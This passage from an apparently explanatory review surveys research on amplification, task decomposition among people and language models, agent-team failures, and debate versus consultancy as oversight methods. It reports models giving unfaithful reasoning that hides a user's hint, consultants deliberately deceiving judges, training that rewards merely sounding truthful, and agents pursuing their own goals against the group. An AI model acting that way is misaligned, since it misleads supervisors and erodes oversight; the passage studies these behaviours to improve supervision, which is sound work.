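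The outcome depends on two settings, the threshold and the percentile used to combine the estimates. If four people say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and lower percentiles give more weight to the most doubtful judge. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to maximize recall, the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. Accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly.

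| | Depth 0 (claim only) | Depth 1 (quotes) | Depth 2 (subclaims and quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The columns for depths 0 and 1 count all 51 trees. Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. The depth 0 results show how much the fitting inflates the figures, because judges who knew nothing about the review reached perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55. At depth 2, one more true claim and one fewer false claim were accepted than at depth 1, too small a difference to show that the extra level helped. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1.

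Other settings gave quite different results for the same judgments at depth 2.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Anyone using the method on a question with an unknown answer would have to choose the settings in advance. Few settings did well, because people who read the same step disagreed widely and, on average, leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

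The estimates still gave some evidence of which claims were false. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its estimates, at least one step scored below 25% in nine of the trees with false claims but in only one of those with true claims. If the truth of the claims had made no difference, a gap that large in this direction would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in 100, although the 25% threshold was also chosen after the fact. The claims probably favored the method, too, because Ought's own staff wrote them, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2.

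Rejecting a whole argument for one weak step also becomes harsher as trees grow. As a hypothetical example, if judges wrongly rejected a sound step 10% of the time, independently of each other, a sound argument with four steps would fail 34% of the time, and one with 40 steps more than 98%. Larger trees therefore need much more reliable judgments of each step, or arguments that can survive the loss of a few steps.

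### A false claim that passed

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. It rested on four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

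The subclaims leave a gap in the argument, although together they seem to settle the matter. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, not of its politics, and no subclaim connects the two. Judges overlooked the gap. The rules allowed the expert arguing against the claim only to quote the review, so the expert could not explain that the argument was missing a step.

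Ought counted nine false claims that passed at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges did not notice that evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was too complicated. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert make claims as well as quote, which would probably have exposed the error about the Chinese film.

Other failures would be harder to fix by changing the rules. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, supported by quotes in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Scattered remarks in the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no 200-character quote could show this. True claims failed for similar reasons. One reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a whole paragraph about its heroine's bad luck, but no single sentence in it says much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger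 trees to capture such evidence, but did not test this.

### What a small tree can show

Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted these difficulties. In his view, ordinary economic life supplies far more evidence about splitting up problems than any experiment could, and at lower cost. He also argued that amplification works only if most important problems can be divided, so it would fail if people regularly encountered problems that they divide badly. He still praised Ought for running the tests.

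Shah, who had expected Relay to do badly, drew a different conclusion. Before anyone played, he estimated that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one of the puzzles, which meant over 250 hours of work and some 1,500 players. He expected a 45-minute puzzle to be much more feasible. He later said he would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems, because explaining one's work to the next person takes up so much of a short turn. On his account, Relay is evidence about how unpractised strangers perform in ten-minute turns.

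Other defenders replied that Ought had always aimed for something much larger. It had discussed extending trees by automating the splitting and reusing stored answers. It also chose hard tasks on which success would support a case for safety but failure would not rule out the idea. Amplification could therefore work even if no affordable group of people ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. The movie-review trees had about four steps, while even a shallow HCH tree can contain more than a thousand people.

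This reply would also protect amplification from almost any other negative result that researchers could feasibly collect. Small trees can still test whether each added level improves on the one below, and amplification needs that improvement at every size. Ought wanted to show such an improvement but could not show one between depths 1 and 2.

The group took at least twelve times as long as one person on the SAT questions, but this counts little against amplification because models are easy to copy. The group has to do better than one member working alone for the length of a single turn, and nobody ran that comparison with Relay. By this standard, solving four puzzles that should each have taken one person at least 20 minutes would be a modest success, unless a skilled player solved them in one turn.

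### From experiments to a product

Ought ended its evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasting questions that have too little data for a statistical model. A forecaster could break a question into parts, attach probabilities and notes, and later see which part had gone wrong. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought said it made the change mainly because human work is too expensive to make good reasoning widely available. Imitating people would probably not take a model far beyond human ability, and learning by trial and error needs faster feedback than long-term forecasts provide. Ought therefore saw forecasting as a way to try out factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate on questions people wanted answered.

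In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought added that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the task was too hard or the method did not work. Their findings also seemed to depend so heavily on the task that they were unlikely to hold for later uses. With a product, real users supplied the tasks. By then Elicit had become a research assistant for searching and summarizing scientific papers, and Ought thought language models were just about good enough to replace crowd workers.

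## Experiments that split tasks among language models

Ought's experiments could not show whether a group does better than one of its members, partly because people differ in skill, are expensive to hire and need time to learn a procedure. Language models remove most of these obstacles. Copies of one model have the same abilities and cost little to run. Each copy can also start with an empty memory, so researchers decide exactly what it sees. A group of such copies is closer to amplification than any human organization is.

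Splitting a task among copies of a model can let the group solve tasks that one copy cannot. It can also make answers more trustworthy, by giving a supervisor better reason to rely on answers they cannot check. Amplification was meant to keep answers trustworthy as models improve, since developers have other ways to make models more capable. Most experiments have tested capability, which can be measured with just a set of questions with known answers.

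### Summarizing a book from its parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied a simplified form of amplification to whole novels. A program cut each book into short passages. A version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of ten or so summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The model learned from summaries that people wrote and from their choices between pairs of summaries. People checked each summary only against the text that the model had received, because reading the whole book would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive.

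For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries of the parts, because errors accumulated at each level. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level of the tree.

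Other errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know that the request was for a dance, and reported a marriage proposal. A reader who doubts the proposal can trace it down the tree to the original passage. But a person who rates a summary higher up sees only the summaries below it, and would count the proposal as accurate. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the chapter summaries can all miss a theme that is spread thinly over a book, such as resentment that grows through small signs.

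### Errors that build up with depth

It is easier to see how errors build up in arithmetic than in novels, because every step has a right answer. The research group EleutherAI asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either directly or by writing out one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, directly | Wrong steps, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
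| 1 | 66% | 15% | 34% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 59% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 80% |

Working in steps multiplied GPT-3's accuracy by about four at one level of nesting and by about eleven at three levels. But accuracy still fell sharply as the nesting deepened. If each level had added the same risk of error, accuracy would have gone from 66% at one level to 44% at two and 29% at three, but it fell faster than that. The model had to copy out a longer expression at each step, so the steps became harder.

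EleutherAI also tried a version closer to amplification, in which GPT-3 split a function into simpler calls, answered them separately and combined the results. Accuracy was 22% with one level of functions, 6% with two and 1% with three. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing, because it first had to work out which steps to take. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so these rates are only of historical interest.

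### Finding the step that failed

If a program splits a task into separate calls to a model, a developer can look for the call that went wrong. Ought (2022) released a tool for this, ICE, which records every call and displays the calls as a tree. The accompanying tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, explained how to amplify models such as GPT-3 by recursive question-answering and debate. According to its chapter *Factored Cognition*, a task must be split up before a model's reasoning can be made explicit enough to supervise.

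Ought used ICE on questions about scientific papers. In one case study from *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a model had to say whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The existing program picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. Using ICE, the researchers found that most errors came from picking the wrong paragraph, so they had the model consider every paragraph and combine the results. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98% on whether there was a placebo, and from 25% to 65% on what it was. Similar work raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on how well participants had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing.

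These are large gains in capability, although the placebo descriptions came from only 20 trials. They provide less evidence about whether imitating human reasoning helps. The program for the placebo question also listed the groups in the trial and checked whether one of them received a placebo, as a careful person might, but this contributed almost nothing. A simple keyword search answered the yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time, though it could rarely describe the placebo.

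Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when models answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, they still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time.

This work is limited as a test of oversight mainly because the developers always had the correct answers. They knew which outputs were wrong and only had to find out why. Someone supervising a model that knows more than they do would first have to notice the error.

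### Answers that follow from the stated steps

Inspecting a model's steps is useful only if its answer depends on them. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought, but the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. For instance, if a user hints at a wrong answer, a model may give that answer and justify it without mentioning the hint.

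Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting up questions reduces this problem. They compared three ways of getting an early version of Anthropic's model Claude to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. In the first row of headings below, "one context" means the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single text. "Separate contexts" means it answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, as a copy in amplification would. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would ask separately when each band formed.

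| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changed after researchers inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts was normally about four points less accurate than chain of thought, but the answers depended more on the stated reasoning and less on the user's hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was about 73% with separate contexts and 65% with chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, a problem that also arose in Ought's experiments with people.

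This is the most direct evidence that splitting up a question can make an answer easier to trust, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model and could observe only how its answers reacted to changes, not its real reasoning. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If a model relies on a mistaken step, its answer will be mistaken too, and the supervisor still has to spot the error.

### One agent or several at equal compute

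More recent experiments mostly use agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without any comparison.
- Centralized: one agent hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
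- Decentralized: all the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid: a central agent coordinates the others, who can also talk to each other directly.

The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran nine models on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. A team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had only a share of that budget. The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

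| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

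Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all benchmarks and designs. The differences between tasks fit Simon's account of when dividing work helps. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and each agent's findings were useful on their own. Making an object in Minecraft takes one agent three short steps, each of which depends on the one before. A team assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

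Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to be worth using only when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. This fits most of the results on the two benchmarks they added later, each with only 20 tasks, but the term in their statistical model that links an agent's success to team size was only suggestive under stricter tests. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the comparison, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold still holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

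Amplification only requires a group to do better than one of its members working alone. A team could therefore do worse than a single agent given the same total compute and still be useful for training. But that single agent could also supply the training answers, so developers would need a reason other than capability to split the work.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes mathematically whether to split a compute budget among agents or give it all to one. It assumes that an agent's advantage over guessing grows as a power β of its compute. Suppose, for example, that 16 agents split a budget equally and take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. If each is only slightly better than chance and their errors are independent, the vote multiplies their advantage by about three. If β is 1/4, splitting the budget halves each agent's advantage, so the group does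 better than one agent with the whole budget. If β is 3/4, each agent keeps only an eighth of the advantage, and the group does worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which makes voting even less useful.

Other work suggests that a single agent can do much of a team's work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gave one agent a library of skills instead of a team of specialized agents. The agent performed nearly as well as the team while processing much less text, until the library contained too many similar skills for it to choose between reliably. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped.

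Splitting a task among agents keeps helping at much larger amounts of compute when the parts are easy to check. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, in which agents split a proof into smaller goals. Extra compute can be used to extend one run or to start a second, independent run. Extending the run was better up to about 22 model calls when agents worked in sequence, and up to about 1,200 when they split the proof into goals.

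### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems for running teams of language models. Their classification, MAST, sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: design problems, such as vague instructions or unclear roles; problems between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it; and missing or faulty checks of the result. They used a language model to label 1,642 transcripts by failure type. They compared these failures with those of human organizations, which can fail because of their structure even if their members are capable.

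Later classifications add failures that office workers might recognize. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep some information private. Its list of failures includes delegating work without using the result, distorting the scope of a task, relying on corroboration that nobody checked, and detecting a problem without acting on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that these failures can be more common. It distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from those that fail "competently", by pursuing their own goals at the expense of the group. Many of the failures it describes are of the first kind.

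| Expectation from human organizations | Evidence from teams of agents |
|---|---|
| Instructions change as they pass down the hierarchy | Agents distort the scope of tasks they receive |
| Nobody can tell good work from bad | Missing and faulty checks are common enough to form a group of their own |
| Coordination costs grow with size | In the fit by Kim and colleagues, doubling a team from four to eight agents triples the number of turns |
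| Workers lose the context | Mixed: agents with a central coordinator left out needed context less often than single agents |
| Conflicting interests distort decisions | Many failures occur without any conflict of interest |

The last row is relevant to Dai's argument, made against Wentworth, that shared interests would remove most of a bureaucracy's inefficiency. Agents on one team usually share a goal and still lose information and skip checks, which supports Wentworth. But these agents are less reliable than the careful people Dai had in mind, so better models might remove some of these failures without changing how the agents are organized.

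Bureaucracy is also only part of the explanation. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures of such systems reported on GitHub. About 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST.

### Correct answers and trustworthy answers

Very little of this recent evidence is about whether a team's answers can be trusted. A higher success rate on a benchmark means that the team is right more often on questions with known answers, but it does not show which of its answers a supervisor should believe when the correct answer is unknown.

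The most relevant result from the comparison of one agent with several concerns checking. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Kim and colleagues also reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Checking is a reason for more confidence, but discussion can also do harm. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views in debate-style teams.

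A team of models can also reach a right answer through a flawed process. *MASIF* (2026) looks for errors in successful runs as well as failed ones, and traces how later steps absorb them or pass them on. Research that starts from failures can miss these errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its method does not capture every problem in runs that end correctly. A supervisor who relied on a team because of its past successes could therefore be trusting a flawed process that happened to produce right answers.

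*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, so somebody has to check the whole system as well as each part. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to amplification in 2018. Verified programming avoids part of the problem, because a proof checker does not depend on the agents' honesty or competence. But it confirms only that a program meets its written specification, and most questions have no such specification.

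The best evidence on trustworthiness is therefore still the 2023 experiment on faithful reasoning, which used a model that is now several generations old. A test closer to the purpose of amplification would show supervisors the work of a single agent or a team, withhold the correct answer, and measure how often they accept a wrong one. It would also need some workers that try to mislead.

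## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, but for several years no language model could reliably reason better than an educated person. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. Their game in which only the debaters could see the photograph already worked this way.

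Between 2022 and 2024, several groups applied debate to reading comprehension. The debaters read a long story, and the judge answers a question about it, relying mainly on what they write. The setup resembles a trial, where the advocates know the file and jurors see only the exhibits. Unlike opposing lawyers, both debaters have the same text, so neither can surprise the other with a new document.

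### The stories and the baselines

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly old science fiction stories. Experimenters favored questions that careful readers answered correctly but most readers given only 45 seconds got wrong. They usually kept two of the four answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, a judge can't rely on general knowledge to answer.

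A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without something to compare it with, and the experiments used several baselines.

- **No debate:** the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher score means that the wording contains clues or that the judge already knows the story.
- **Consultancy:** a single expert who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions and then decides whether to believe the expert.
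- **Full text:** someone who has read the whole story answers, which shows roughly the best that a judge could do.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training a chatbot on people's ratings. Such training can teach a model merely to sound truthful, which a consultant defending a wrong answer does deliberately.

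### Arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers. Each writer argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds to search the story, so it was only partly hidden from them.

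| What the judges could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 68.0% |
| The story and the writers' quotes | 73.3% |
| The story, the quotes and the arguments | 71.7% |

These figures cover about half of the questions, the ones whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The ranking was the same on the rest. The quotes helped judges, but adding the arguments did not help further. However, the quotes came from the same opposing writers as the arguments, so judges who saw only quotes were already seeing part of a debate. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them misleading.

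Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of rebuttals. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. In the rebuttal, the other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

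This time the judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotes alone, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When judges were paid in a way that rewarded abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they made about as many errors with arguments as without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

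Poor writing does not seem to explain these results. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. About 90% of the rebuttals for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. However, some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended to some extent, which leaves less of a truth to find through debate.

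### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and recruited better debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The participants took turns debating and judging.

The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of exact quotes from the story, which were highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and either ended the debate or continued. A consultant had twice the space, so the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

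| Experts and format | Number | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two formats were equally good. The researchers estimated that even someone with the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were faulty. Debates showed the judge 3.5% of the story on average, and consultancies 5.8%.

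The difference is larger in the judges' scores. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gives the right answer a 90% probability loses about 0.15 points, and one who gives it 10% loses about 3.3. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, where they would have done better to stop immediately at 50%.

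The errors in consultancies came mostly from missing evidence. In 13 of the 25 human consultancies that misled the judge, the judge could not get a consultant defending the wrong answer to reveal the key passage. Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In 11 of the 24 debates where the judge erred, the honest debater overlooked important evidence, which more skill might fix. Judges also commonly erred by ending the debate too early, for example after a single round, before anyone had a chance to expose a lie.

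GPT-4 was a weak advocate. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of its quotes in debates repeated earlier ones. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. This is perhaps because it defended wrong answers so badly that judges noticed, while its arguments for right answers still left them with some doubt.

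Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of participants changed during the experiment. They checked their results with partial controls, but some of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy could come from these differences.

### Models that argue more persuasively

At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan tested whether models could take over both roles. His *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a simplified debate in which two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because models failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. A program checked every quote against the story, and the judge, also a version of Claude 2, was instructed to trust only quotes that passed.

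The debater was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge was trained on the right answers to 1,586 questions, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite the same training, so the improvement came from reading arguments better. Accuracy of 67% without arguments is well above chance, which suggests that the wording of the answers hinted at the right one or that Claude 2 had been trained on some of the texts. Michael and colleagues had warned that the stories were probably in the training data of such models.

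Radhakrishnan hoped to find that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but saw no strong effect. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find one, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Instead of training their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, they had it write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that had not read the story chose the one it found most convincing. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program again marked which quotes were genuine.

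GPT-4-Turbo also served as the judge. It was right 48% of the time without a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time. To avoid selecting human judges by using the right answers, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and explained their verdicts best. The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gap between it and 88% is approximate. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%.

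Khan and colleagues then measured persuasiveness without using the right answers. They had 20 versions of four models debate each other and used the wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. More persuasive models therefore led to more accurate verdicts when copies of the same model debated each other. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate, because selecting the most convincing drafts helped wrong consultants more than right ones.

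This supports the central hope of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but only under weak optimization, since choosing among 16 drafts optimizes much less than training does. The same model also chose the drafts and served as the main judge, and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker when a different model chose them. These models had also learned to be honest assistants, and some conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this, since a debater who gives up makes debate look better than it is.

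### Why the later results were better

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Experts | Judge's own access to the story | Turns | After a debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 90 seconds | 1 | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotes alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | Up to 5 minutes | 2 | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotes alone |
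| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | None | 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Anthropic's update | Claude 2, trained | None | 1 | 77.7% | 67.0% with no debate |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | None | 3 | 76% | 54% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | None | 3 | 88% | 78% in consultancy |

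Michael and colleagues thought their debates worked better than earlier ones partly because judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this by having some people only read finished debates while others questioned the debaters after each round. Both groups were equally accurate, and model judges did worse when they asked questions. Irving and Askell's informal debates had suggested that questions help, but questions may matter more for technical subjects than for short stories.

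More rounds did not help either. The rebuttals in the two-turn experiment made no difference, and Claude 2 helped its judge without them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges lost accuracy after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. The threat of a reply might still keep debaters honest, as Michael and colleagues argued, but none of these tests isolates that effect.

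Verified quotes made a clear difference when the story was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was less accurate when debaters could only argue, because the liar could invent things more freely, and more accurate when they could only quote. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side. Four fifths of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. But a lack of verified quotes can't explain the negative results of 2022, since Parrish and colleagues' judges also saw exact quotes and could click on each to read it in context.

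Extra time alone is not a good explanation. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and in the two-turn experiment, five minutes did not make the arguments useful. Nobody compared casual workers with judges who had months of practice, as some judges in Michael and colleagues' study had.

The debaters' skill does explain why GPT-4's debates did not beat its consultancies in 2023 while GPT-4-Turbo's did a few months later. When Khan and colleagues ran debates between weaker models, human judges were less accurate. Julian Michael similarly told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for some results to show. Skill explains the failures of 2022 less convincingly, because professional writers produced those arguments and the researchers rated them highly.

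The remaining possible explanation is the judge's access to the story, which none of these experiments varied while keeping everything else the same. Michael and colleagues suspected that it mattered. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters, while one who can search it may pay little attention to their arguments. Parrish and colleagues' judges were already right about three times in four without any arguments. If lack of access is the main reason for the better results, we can learn more from them about supplying missing facts than about settling a dispute that the judge could look into alone.

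### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge who always believes the consultant has an accuracy of exactly 50%. A real assistant would be right more often. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. A judge who accepted these answers would have been more accurate than both the human and the model judges of its debates.

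Michael and colleagues chose equal odds so that consultancy and debate would start from the same point. The 92.5% also depends on GPT-4-Turbo answering honestly, which a supervisor can't take for granted. Still, equal odds lower the consultancy baseline even when the consultant is honest, because the judge has reason to doubt every consultant. A ten-point lead over that baseline does not mean debate would beat an ordinary assistant by ten points.

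Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy* (2024). The consultant chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. If the truth is easier to argue for, the consultant will choose the right answer even if it has no preference for the truth. Michael and colleagues' consultants convinced judges less often with wrong answers than with right ones, so a consultant trying to convince the judge would usually have chosen the right answer.

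Roger argued that open consultancy could even beat debate. If right answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly random, a debate's verdict is little better than a coin toss. A consultant who can't predict the judge's reaction will still choose to argue for the right answer every time, because it is more likely to convince the judge.

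Critics replied that a non-expert who hears only one side may find a false argument as convincing as a true one. A layperson could accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational one day and a proof that it is irrational another day, but in a debate would have to choose between them. Khan and colleagues' results partly support this, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Another reply was that the fair comparison is with a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers, as in the original 2018 game.

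Later work on trained debaters included two other baselines that give the judge both sides. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses two consultants, one arguing for each answer, and the experimenters combine the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but the consultants do not respond to each other.

| Format | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
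|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both kinds of question. Judges who heard two independent consultants together made up almost all of that gap on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Judges therefore gain mostly from hearing the evidence for each answer, and less from the exchange between the debaters. This fits the results of Anthropic's debaters, who never saw each other's arguments.

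### Later tests

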